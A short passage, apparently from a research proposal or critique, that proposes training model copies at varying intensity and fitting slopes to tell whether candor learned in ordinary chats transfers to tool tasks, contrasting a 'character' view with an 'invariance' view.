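A single percentage in each cell would still not separate how well candor transfers from how much of it the model learned. The researchers should therefore train several copies of the model on each dataset, from lightly to heavily, and fit a line that predicts candor in each test from candor in ordinary chats. A slope near 1 on tool tasks for models trained only on chats would strongly support the character view. A slope near 0 that rose sharply once the training data included other tool tasks would favor the invariance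 view.
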